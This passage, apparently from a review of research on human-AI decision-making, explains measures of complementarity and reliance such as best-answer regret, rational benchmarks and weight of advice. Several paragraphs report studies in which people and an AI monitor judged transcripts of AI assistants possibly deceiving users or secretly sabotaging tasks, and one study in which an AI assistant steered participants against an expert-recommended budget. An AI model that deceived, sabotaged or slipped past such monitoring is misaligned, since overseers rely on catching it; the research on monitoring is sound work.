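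*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists several weaknesses of the more common definition. It can be checked only once the correct answers are known, so it cannot help a doctor decide whom to believe today. It is purely relative, so a team with 42% accuracy passes if the person and the AI each reach only 40% alone. It is also a yes-or-no property that ignores the size of the gain and the resources used to achieve it. A team that gets one more case in 1,000 right than the AI will pass, even if it takes twice as long over every decision. Regret measures the size of the difference, but it shares the other weaknesses.

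### Two meta-analyses of human–AI teams

The best-known evidence on complementary performance is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, most of them on AI systems that predate today's language models. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Across 370 results, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

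According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI teams had losses in making decisions and gains in creating content. Teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than either alone when people were stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, which left open the possibility that the problem was going away.

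*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated successor to the earlier analysis, built by the same three researchers. AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the results. The system covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. The October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 |
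|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer studies give no sign that the shortfall is disappearing. However, the −0.35 comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never test the AI by itself. The results also vary widely, and without eight outlying experiments the figure is −0.20, which is still clearly negative. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to teams. In a small experiment, the higher of two averages is often higher partly by luck, so picking the better source after seeing the results tends to overestimate how well that source performs.

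Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI teams performed better, relative to the stronger of the two working alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which explanations had little effect. But a team can outperform people alone simply by following a stronger AI more often, and the researchers treat all these patterns as hypotheses.

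Both analyses compare teams with the better single source. They give only a lower bound on best-answer regret, which must be at least as large as any shortfall in the team's accuracy against that source.

### How much of the available gain do teams capture?

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) calculates the captured share for an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. The 1,621 participants either judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the law-school admission test. Of these participants, 283 worked alone, and the rest saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before they responded.

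Nobody in the AI group gave a first answer, so Riedl and Weidmann used the answers of people who worked alone. The imaginary chooser scores 1 on each question the AI gets right. On the others, it scores the share of unaided people who got the question right. In the invented example, the AI is right in 80% of cases and unaided people are right in half of the rest, so this method gives the correct figure of 90%. Researchers can therefore calculate best-answer accuracy and regret without a two-step protocol, but they need one to break the errors down by cause.

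| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Best-answer accuracy | Regret | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 5.7% | 38% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 8.9% | 36% |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% | 16.2% | 21% |

The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks but missed most of the available gain. People with AI scored 6 to 25 points higher than people alone on the questions the AI got right, and 11 to 14 points lower on the questions it got wrong. They did worse on all 23 of the questions it got wrong. The teams' success on the logic questions is uncertain because there were only 20 of them. When Riedl and Weidmann treated these as a sample of the questions that could have been on the test, the teams' advantage could have been anywhere from −2.1 to 9.9 points.

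The share was far smaller in a broader test of more recent AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can still add anything when the AI is much better than they are. They took questions from eight existing collections. Some required a web search or reading a long story, and others were logic puzzles or graduate-level science problems. Three collections consisted of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving a user or secretly sabotaging a task, and people had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious.

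At least three online raters answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. They also asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, took its most common answer, and averaged its reported confidence. The raters and the model answered separately, and a rule then chose between their answers. The "team" was therefore a procedure rather than a person weighing advice, but the measure works the same way.

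The researchers used 634 questions to set up the rules. They first adjusted the confidence scores so that answers with a score of 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. They then searched for the confidence thresholds that gave the most right answers. One of the two best rules used the human answer only when the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the raters' confidence was above another, and otherwise used the AI's answer. The researchers then applied the rules to 952 new questions.

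| Who was right | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the human majority | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% |

The human majority was right on 49.9% of the questions, the AI on 68.9% and the combination on 69.3%. Always choosing the better of the human and AI answers would have been right on 77.8% (the best-answer accuracy). The combination therefore got four more questions right than the AI alone, out of a possible 85, or 4.7% of the available gain. Those four could easily be due to chance, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small an effect.

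The rule failed because it sent only nine of the 85 questions to the human raters. The AI's average confidence on the 85 was 65%, lower than on questions it got right but higher than the 52% on questions everyone got wrong. A low threshold therefore mainly selects questions that people can't answer either. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5%. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

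Showing people the AI's suggestions did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues gave raters the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for 122 questions on which it was least confident. The raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI answered correctly. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

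An earlier project with the same lead researcher had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters and an AI to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the human majority on 80.6%. Using the human answer whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%. On the 280 sentences that this rule gave to people, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Low confidence identified sentences that were harder for the AI than for people, and the later study lacked such a signal.

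Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. But as the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that included the AI's judgment became harmful.

The contrast between the two projects also calls for some caution. The later one used a single model and raters without specialist knowledge, and on the graduate-level science questions the right answer was always the first option, which the raters chose more often than chance. Experts might have contributed more knowledge that the AI lacked. But the size of the possible gain is clearly a poor guide to how much of it anyone can achieve.

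### Lucky guesses

Some of the available gain may be impossible to achieve. If an AI is right on 80% of yes/no questions and a person answers them by tossing a coin, then in 100 cases the AI makes 20 mistakes and the coin is right in about 10 of them. Best-answer accuracy is therefore 90%, and would be 97.5% with three coins, even though coin tosses contain no information about the answers and nobody could use them to improve on the AI.

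Regret can also be positive when a person is right to ignore advice. The person in the example is right 70% of the time alone. If her advice came from coin flips and she ignored it, best-answer accuracy would be 85%, because the coin would be right in half of her 300 mistakes. Her regret would be 15%, the difference between 85% and her own 70%.

This objection is serious, as the invented example shows. The person in it is right in 100 of the AI's 200 mistakes, so coin flips in place of her answers would give the same 90% best-answer accuracy. She is right in 75% of the cases that the AI gets right, so she isn't guessing, but the 90% alone is no reason to think that she can tell when to overrule the AI. The rational benchmark addresses this problem directly, because it is the best score available to someone who doesn't know the truth.

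A simple check is to work out how much of the available gain would come from guessing. With *k* equally likely options, a guesser is right on about 1/*k* of the questions the AI gets wrong. Taking the better answer each time, an AI with 80% accuracy and a guesser would together reach 90% on yes/no questions, 85% with four options, and barely more than 80% when people have to write the answer themselves.

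This check casts doubt on two of Xu and colleagues' results. They call deception particularly promising because it supplied 28 of the 85 questions on which only people were right. The deception questions were all yes/no, and the AI got 49 of them wrong. Random guessing would get 24 or 25 of those 49 right on average, compared with the raters' 28. The largest apparent gain, 21.9 points, was on the sabotage transcripts. There the raters were right on 14 of the AI's 27 mistakes, about what guessing would get, and on only 42% of the transcripts overall.

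Xu and colleagues have a reason to think more than luck was involved. When they read the sabotage transcripts, they found that people tended to catch behaviour resembling everyday fraud, while the AI caught wrong amounts and other deviations buried in routine operations. If this pattern is real, a rule could use it to decide which transcripts people should read. But patterns are easy to find in 14 cases after the fact, so a fair test would need new transcripts. The results on questions that required a web search are more convincing, because raters typed in their answers and could rarely be right by accident. The combining rule also did best on these questions, capturing about 27% of the available gain.

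Guessing can also make people look more useful than a second AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of its questions and an AI on 65.3%. Best-answer accuracy was 78.1% to 79.1% for pairs of humans and AI, but 74.9% for two different AI models, whose mistakes overlapped more. The paper concludes that human judgments contribute more complementary information. That may well be true, but mistakes made by random guessing would also overlap less. Choosing between the human and AI answers was only slightly more accurate than using the better source alone, as one would expect if much of the difference in best-answer accuracy were luck.

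The problem predates research on human–AI teams. Computer scientists have long used the same calculation to estimate how well a group of classification programs could do together. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), on programs that infer a writer's first language, warns that a program that is right by chance can inflate the estimate. Its stricter alternative ranks the answers by how many programs chose them and counts a case as right only if the correct answer is among the top few. This works for a large group, where the other programs easily outvote a lucky one, but not for one person and one AI, because the top two answers always include both of theirs.

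### A ceiling, with exceptions

Luck can only raise best-answer accuracy, so a low figure is more informative than a high one. Suppose that an AI is right in 80% of cases and best-answer accuracy is 82%. No method of choosing between its answers and the person's could gain more than 2 points over the AI alone, so a hospital need not look for one. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a best-answer accuracy of 77.5% on 89 items, compared with 62.9% for the AI alone, but warns that the gap does not provide a usable rule for choosing between the AI and the experts.

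Lee likewise treats the figure as an upper limit for reference, not a target, but it is a limit only for teams that choose between two existing answers. A person and a chatbot can also work out an answer that neither would have given alone. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and in conversation with a language model. They estimate that, on questions the person and the AI were both likely to get wrong, people who were unusually good at working with the AI beat the best-answer standard by 7 points. The estimate comes from a statistical model and is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

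The measure is most practical for finding cases to review. In the example, a reviewer could go through the 80 cases of missed help and check what the person could have known at the time. If the AI had pointed to a clear abnormality on the scan and she had not looked at it, training or a better display might help. If the scan was ambiguous and the AI gave only a different verdict, she may have had no good reason to change her mind, and the error would seem avoidable only in hindsight.

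## Regret against what a rational decision-maker could achieve

Best-answer regret counts unavoidable errors against people because it compares them with a chooser who already knows the correct answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares them with an ideal chooser who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. The ideal chooser knows how often the person and the AI are right in cases that look like this one, but not which of them is right this time. By this standard, following wrong advice is not a mistake if the AI was more likely than the person to be right in such cases.

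The framework responds to a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Many teams do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. But researchers who sort the errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow the AI less. Both diagnoses fit the person in the invented example, who would have gained 2 points by copying the AI every time but accepted 65% of its wrong answers.

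### Five quantities

Guo and colleagues treat each case as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's answer. They then define:

- *Reliance level*: the share of disagreements between person and AI in which the final answer follows the AI.
- *Rational baseline*: the score from using the same source every time, whichever of the two is better on average.
- *Rational benchmark*: the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, with all the information at hand.
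- *Value of complementation*: the rational benchmark minus the rational baseline.
- *Benchmark at the person's own reliance level*: the best expected score for someone who has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the person did, but can choose which ones. (Their name for this is the "mis-reliant rational benchmark".)

The standard for reliance is how often a rational decision-maker would follow the AI. A person who follows it less often under-relies, and one who follows it more often over-relies.

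In the example, the person and the AI disagree in 300 cases, and the AI is right in 200 of them. If the record contains only the two answers, these 300 cases can't be told apart, and the AI has a two-in-three chance of being right in each. The best policy is to always follow the AI, which scores 80%. The benchmark then equals the baseline, so the value of complementation is zero. This answers the lucky-guess objection to best-answer regret, because replacing the person's first answers with coin flips would leave the benchmark at 80%.

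Now suppose that she also recorded how confident she was in each first answer.

| Her confidence | Disagreements | Person right | AI right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 100 | 70 | 30 | Keep her answer |
| Unsure | 200 | 30 | 170 | Follow the AI |

The ideal chooser keeps her answer in the 100 confident cases, getting 70 right, and follows the AI in the 200 unsure ones, getting 170 right. Adding the 600 cases that both got right gives 840 right answers, so the benchmark is 84%. Its reliance level is 200 / 300 = 66.7%, and the value of complementation is 4 points.

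Her best-answer regret was 12 points. Six of those points are her shortfall from the new benchmark (84% − 78%). The other six come from the 30 confident cases in which she was wrong and the 30 unsure cases in which she was right, and no one could have identified those cases from the record.

### Following the AI too rarely, and in the wrong cases

She followed the AI in 160 of the 300 disagreements (the 120 corrections she accepted and the 40 right answers she gave up), a reliance level of 53.3%. An ideal chooser limited to 160 would use them all on unsure cases, where the AI is right 85% of the time. The remaining 40 unsure cases would go to her own answer, which is right 15% of the time:

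600 + 70 + (160 × 85%) + (40 × 15%) = 812, or 81.2%

This figure divides her 6-point shortfall in two:

- *Reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely = 84% − 81.2% = 2.8 points
- *Discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases = 81.2% − 78% = 3.2 points

The reliance loss comes from the 40 unsure cases in which she should also have followed the AI. In each of these, she loses 0.7 right answers on average (0.85 − 0.15). The discrimination loss is what we would expect if she followed the AI in about 29 confident cases and 131 unsure ones, instead of 160 unsure ones.

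By this definition she under-relies, because she accepts 89% of the AI's right answers while the ideal chooser accepts 96%. Both accept 65% of its wrong answers. The ideal chooser cannot avoid the 100 errors that she and the AI share, and it follows the AI in the 30 unsure cases where she alone was right, so even the best available policy accepts 130 of the 200 wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues measure loss by the score because the distance between two reliance levels can be misleading. Her reliance level is 13.3 points too low, which lowers her accuracy by 2.8 points. A level 13.3 points too high would lower it by only 1.6, because following the AI when she is confident does less damage than ignoring it when she is unsure. If neither her judgment nor the AI's advice were informative, every reliance level would give the same score. The score can also measure something other than accuracy.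 For example, a hospital could weight missed cancers more heavily than false alarms, which would change the ideal reliance level.

They also divide each loss by the value of complementation, to express it as a share of the possible gain. For this person the results are 70% and 80%, which add up to more than 100% because she did worse than the baseline. These ratios become very large when the value of complementation is small, and the division is impossible with the answers alone, so it is safer to report the losses in points.

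The calculation has to be done person by person. If one person follows the AI in a third of disagreements and another follows it every time, their average is the ideal 66.7%. But even if they chose perfectly when to follow it at those rates, the first would lose 7 points and the second 4.

A large reliance loss suggests telling people how accurate the AI is compared with them, while a large discrimination loss suggests helping them recognise the kinds of case the AI gets wrong. Guo and colleagues concede that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

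### Estimating the benchmark from data

With only two levels of confidence, a researcher can find the benchmark by counting. Real information is usually more varied. Every hotel review, for example, is worded differently, so there are no identical cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark.

The upper bound is calculated as if the collected data showed the true odds. If a review appears with one correct label, the ideal chooser takes that label as certain. This is overfitting, in which a rule fits the accidents of one dataset, and it means the ideal chooser again benefits from hindsight. When the record includes the full text of each case, the upper bound equals the best-answer accuracy.

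For the lower bound, they group similar cases with k-means, a standard clustering method, and find the better choice for each group. Grouping discards detail, and losing detail cannot help an ideal decision-maker, so the result should not exceed the true benchmark as long as the groups are large enough to estimate the odds reliably. Too many small groups would cause overfitting again, so they choose the number of groups by forming them on one part of the data and checking the score on the rest.

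In the invented example, the benchmark rises as the disagreements are split into more groups. It is 80% with all 300 in one group, 84% with two groups sorted by confidence, and 90% with each case in its own group.

The choice of benchmark also affects how the loss divides. Against the 90% benchmark, her reliance loss would be 4 points and her discrimination loss 8, because an ideal chooser with hindsight could reach 86% at her reliance level. Discrimination loss would rise from about half of her shortfall to two-thirds, and much of the increase would penalize her for not predicting chance outcomes.

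Guo and colleagues measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the whole calculation on many random samples of the recorded decisions. This shows the effect of limited data, but it doesn't correct the upper bound, which is too high in every sample.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound led to the same conclusions.

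One of the three, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
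| The AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87.0% |

People did better the more strongly the display pushed them towards the AI, but every group would have done better still by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues find that the benchmark is only slightly above the baseline here, because people's own judgments added little. The AI was so much better than people that no display could have helped them far outperform it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

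They also compare the two most successful displays, highlighted words and a statement of the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar with both, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. They suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people tell good advice from bad. That explanation is hard to accept, because the statement was the same for every review and so could not show which answers were wrong. Lai and Tan also found that falsely describing the AI as 50% accurate still gave better results than saying nothing about its accuracy, so people were not using the number as a measure of accuracy. The original data do give some support for the difference in discrimination loss, since the accuracy statement produced the largest gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice.

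In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people in a pilot study, so that the AI would not be overwhelmingly better. Riedl and Weidmann's figures on captured gains come from the same experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed only its 20 logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw short arguments for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for the top answer with the second added only when the AI was unsure.

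The teams achieved complementary performance, but no group that saw arguments did significantly better than the group that saw only the AI's confidence. Arguments for the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were over-relying on the AI.

The reanalysis partly supports this, since participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal chooser would. But this lowered their scores very little, because the best score available at their reliance levels was almost as high as the full benchmark. Nearly all of the loss was therefore discrimination loss, meaning that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. This suggests that a general warning not to trust the AI too much would achieve almost nothing, and that explanations would have to help people spot the questions it gets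 wrong.

This is the framework's most useful result, but it is tentative for two reasons. First, on a four-option question, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case it doesn't matter whose answer is followed. A wide range of reliance levels can therefore earn the top score in hindsight, which keeps reliance loss low almost automatically. Second, the lower bound is a weaker check than it seems. If the researcher splits the answers at random, each of the 20 questions will appear in both parts of the data, so the check cannot show whether the ideal chooser's rule would work on new questions.

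Another difficulty is that the experiment has no first answers from its participants, so Guo and colleagues substitute random draws from the answers that unaided people gave to the same question. Suppose that 60% of people would choose option B without help, and that the AI also recommends B. If the borrowed first answer is C, a participant who never looked at the AI's advice still has a 60% chance of choosing B, and would then seem to have followed it. The over-reliance in this experiment could therefore be partly an artefact of the substitution. The estimate of the total shortfall is more reliable than its breakdown into parts.

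In the remaining experiment, some participants did answer before seeing the tool's estimate. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online workers to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For 25 offenders, a statistical tool that was right about 66% of the time gave them an estimate. Roughly half the participants saw the estimate alongside the offender's profile. The others answered first and could then revise. Final accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

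Guo and colleagues think this similarity is misleading. The baseline was slightly higher in the group that saw the estimate from the start, so the same accuracy is a worse result for that group. They also find that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Giving a first answer may therefore help people follow the tool about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it. But the data on reliance levels are not equally good for the two groups, because only one group gave real first answers.

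Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a probability and a yes/no prediction, and the reanalysis concludes that people were better at the probabilities, partly because these scored much higher. But much of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which is 1 minus the squared difference between the answer and the outcome. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.75, while yes/no answers that are right 57.6% of the time get 0.576. Better evidence is that the tool improved people's probability estimates compared with those of people working alone, but hardly improved their yes/no answers.

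### A simpler way to separate the two problems

A more recent analysis reaches broadly similar conclusions without a rational benchmark. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including data from all three of these experiments. They borrowed from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the "signal" is that the AI's advice is correct. The two measures use relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), and *z* converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve:

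- Discrimination ability = *z*(RAIR) − *z*(1 − RSR)
- Response bias = −½ × [*z*(RAIR) + *z*(1 − RSR)]

A positive bias means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative bias means that they tend to accept it. With RAIR and RSR both at 60%, the person in the example has a discrimination ability of 0.51 and a bias of zero. She would do better to lean towards accepting advice, because the AI is right in two out of three disagreements.

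When people disagreed with the AI across the ten datasets, they accepted 34% of its right advice and rejected 80% of its wrong advice. Those rates give a discrimination ability of about 0.43, close to hers, but a strong bias against advice, at about 0.63. By Berger and colleagues' figures, people were right in roughly 52% of disagreements and would have been right in 62% if they had always followed the AI.

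The balance between the two problems varied with the task. Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This procedure was 4.45 points more accurate overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. On the hotel reviews, people receiving AI advice could have closed the gap just by following it more often. On Bansal and colleagues' book reviews, people already had little bias for or against the AI's advice, so they would have needed to get much better at telling right advice from wrong. The book review result agrees with the reanalysis of the logic questions, although the task is different.

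The signal detection measures are much easier to calculate because they need only two percentages. Unlike the losses in Guo and colleagues' framework, they don't show how much each problem reduces the number of right answers.

### What the record leaves out

A rational benchmark is accurate only if it includes everything relevant that people knew. If the researcher in the invented example had not asked about confidence, she would have calculated the best score at the participant's reliance level of 53.3% as 75.3%. The participant actually scored 78%, so the discrimination loss would have been −2.7 points. In theory, a negative loss is impossible because nobody can do better than the ideal use of the same information, so it suggests that the participant knew something the researcher didn't record. Doctors who have talked to the patient often have such information. If a doctor's mistakes lower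 her score by more than the conversation raises it, the loss will still be positive, and the researcher will have no sign that the benchmark is too low.

Recording more about each case leaves fewer cases of each kind. Ten yes/no findings on a scan can occur in 1,024 combinations, so 300 disagreements would average less than one per combination. The researcher would have to group the combinations, and the benchmark would depend on the grouping.

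Restricting the choice to the person's own answer or the AI's also means that the discrimination loss can be misleading when people give a different answer. In the example, she abandoned ten correct answers that the AI shared and corrected ten errors that it shared, and the two effects happen to cancel. Without the ten corrections, her accuracy would have been 77% and her discrimination loss one point higher, at 4.2 points, although that extra point would have nothing to do with choosing between her answer and the AI's.

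Such cases are not rare. The participants in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment who answered first changed 10.2% of their yes/no predictions, but their agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. About 7% of predictions must have moved to the tool's answer and 3% away from it. The display may be to blame, because it gave the tool's estimate as a percentage and left people to work out which answer that implied. Many would have worked it out differently from the researchers, since participants predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases where they themselves had put the chance below 50%. (The same figures imply a reliance level of only about 18%.)

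Having the information needed to answer a question is also different from working out the answer. An offender's profile leaves the outcome uncertain however well someone reads it, whereas a logic question contains everything needed to solve it. An ideal reasoner would always know which answer to a logic question was right, so best-answer accuracy is by definition the rational benchmark for such questions. This doesn't make the benchmark any easier for a tired test-taker to reach.

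### How much each piece of information could add

The same researchers have since shifted their attention from whom people follow to what each piece of information could contribute. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much an ideal decision-maker could gain by adding the available evidence to people's recorded decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turn this into a general measure, which for a new piece of information is:

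complementary information value = best score with the decisions and the new information − best score with the decisions alone

Any information people have used should show up in their decisions. If a doctor's decisions and the patient's age together allow much better predictions than the decisions alone, the doctor has not made full use of the age. The ideal decision-maker can give any answer and is no longer restricted to two choices.

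In the invented example, adding the AI's answers to the person's first answers raises the best possible accuracy from 70% to 80%. Adding her first answers to the AI's doesn't raise it at all, but adding her confidence as well raises it by 4 percentage points. A hospital might gain more by asking her how sure she is than by training her to answer more accurately.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to videos that people had to classify as real or computer-generated fakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions contained.

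The measure can also distinguish between AI systems that are about equally accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a better score on a fixed test shows that an AI's answers are more valuable on their own, while a team's performance depends on what the AI and the person know together. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI systems. Participants saw six facts about each house, two of them under meaningless names such as "Feature X". One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-fact AI to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. In theory, the six-fact AI could still improve people's own estimates more than twice as much as the other.

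Doubling the theoretical value made little practical difference. The first AI reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96. An explanation that highlighted where the first AI had information that people lacked raised its benefit to 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for a standard explanation. The ranking matched the prediction, but the researchers had built the difference in knowledge into the task.

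An experiment shows an even wider gap between information that is valuable in theory and information that people can use. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a document and point out relevant details that an existing recommendation had missed. They asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large group of raters. All participants saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group.

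| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Details chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Details that the recommendation had missed | 60.9% |
| A direct prediction from a strong model | 48.2% |

In theory, the direct prediction was the most informative of these, but it did not help at all. Pointing out missed details raised accuracy by 11 points, even though they were already in the conversation. An ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from this, so the rational benchmark would have been the same without it.

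## Measuring reliance on numerical estimates, free text and conversation

The measures above require that each answer is either right or wrong and that the person either follows the AI or doesn't. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. A forecaster can move part of the way towards an AI's number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter may keep one paragraph and rewrite another, and may have had no draft of their own before seeing the chatbot's.

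### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moved towards the advice, divided by the distance to it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they copied it. A weight above 1 means the person overshot the advice, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

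The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis is inverted, dividing the distance to the advice by the distance moved. It gives 20 / 15 = 1.33 here, and the score rises as the person moves less. It also ignores direction, so a person who moved from 40 to 25 would score the same as one who moved from 40 to 55. The error probably had little effect, since only one of their 22 studies used numerical answers.

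The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight alone doesn't measure the quality of someone's reliance. We also have to compare their errors before and after the advice. All the rows below describe the same move from 40 to 55.

| Correct answer | Error before | Error after | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0 | 15 | 0.75 |

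The closest equivalent to a harmful switch is a revision that increases the error, as in the last two rows. The size of the increase also matters, because a revision that adds 15 to the error is more harmful than one that adds 5.

Best-answer regret also means something different for numerical estimates, because the better of the two initial estimates no longer limits how accurate the final one can be. People can beat both by choosing a number between them. If the correct answer is 50, the person's first estimate and the AI's are both off by 10, but the final estimate is off by only 5, so regret is −5.

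How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is:

best weight = (person's average squared error) / (person's + AI's average squared error)

If a person is typically off by 20 and an AI by 10, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The combined estimate is then typically off by 8.9, which is better than either alone. With a weight of 0.4, it would typically be off by 12.6, which is worse than copying the AI's estimate.

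*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found in a forecasting experiment that people gave advice an average weight of 0.38 when it came from an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 when it came from a personal AI and 0.44 when it came from a human expert. Average error fell in all three blocks of the experiment (from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first), so people gained from the advice, though they might have gained more by weighting it differently.

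These averages leave out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because a tiny gap can produce a very large ratio. The researchers also set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1, which makes the average more stable but hides when people moved away from the advice or overshot it. An average of 0.4 could also come from people copying the advice 40% of the time and ignoring it otherwise, rather than always moving 40% of the way toward it.

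### What changes with a chatbot

Weight of advice requires the adviser to name a number, which may not happen in a conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) could record the suggested amount only in conversations where the adviser named one.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that several other assumptions fail. The two-step protocol requires a clear separation between the person's contribution and the AI's, but people ask, read, object and ask again, and the AI may influence how they frame the problem long before they decide. A long answer can be partly right. For career or relationship advice, there may be no correct answer. And if a user accepts a chatbot's argument for option A but chooses option B, it isn't obvious whether she relied on the chatbot.

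When people use a chatbot, they often have no first answer, because they turn to it when they have no idea. A researcher can make them guess, but giving up a guess is a smaller loss than giving up a considered judgment. The AI's answer also depends on what the person asks, so best-answer regret has no obvious reference point. The chatbot might have given the right answer to a better question, and it is unclear whether that answer should count as available to the person.

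Switches towards an AI's position can be measured without a known correct answer, although Ibrahim and colleagues say that measures of switching presume one. Measures of harmful and helpful switches do. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant and decided again. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks and that the budget was too high, but it never recommended a decision. The researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. This is a reasonable measure of persuasion, but without a correct answer it doesn't show whether the persuasion did any harm.

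### Scoring drafts before and after

A rubric, which lists what a good text should contain, can substitute for right and wrong answers. The person writes a draft alone, then revises it with the AI. Raters score both versions without knowing which is which.

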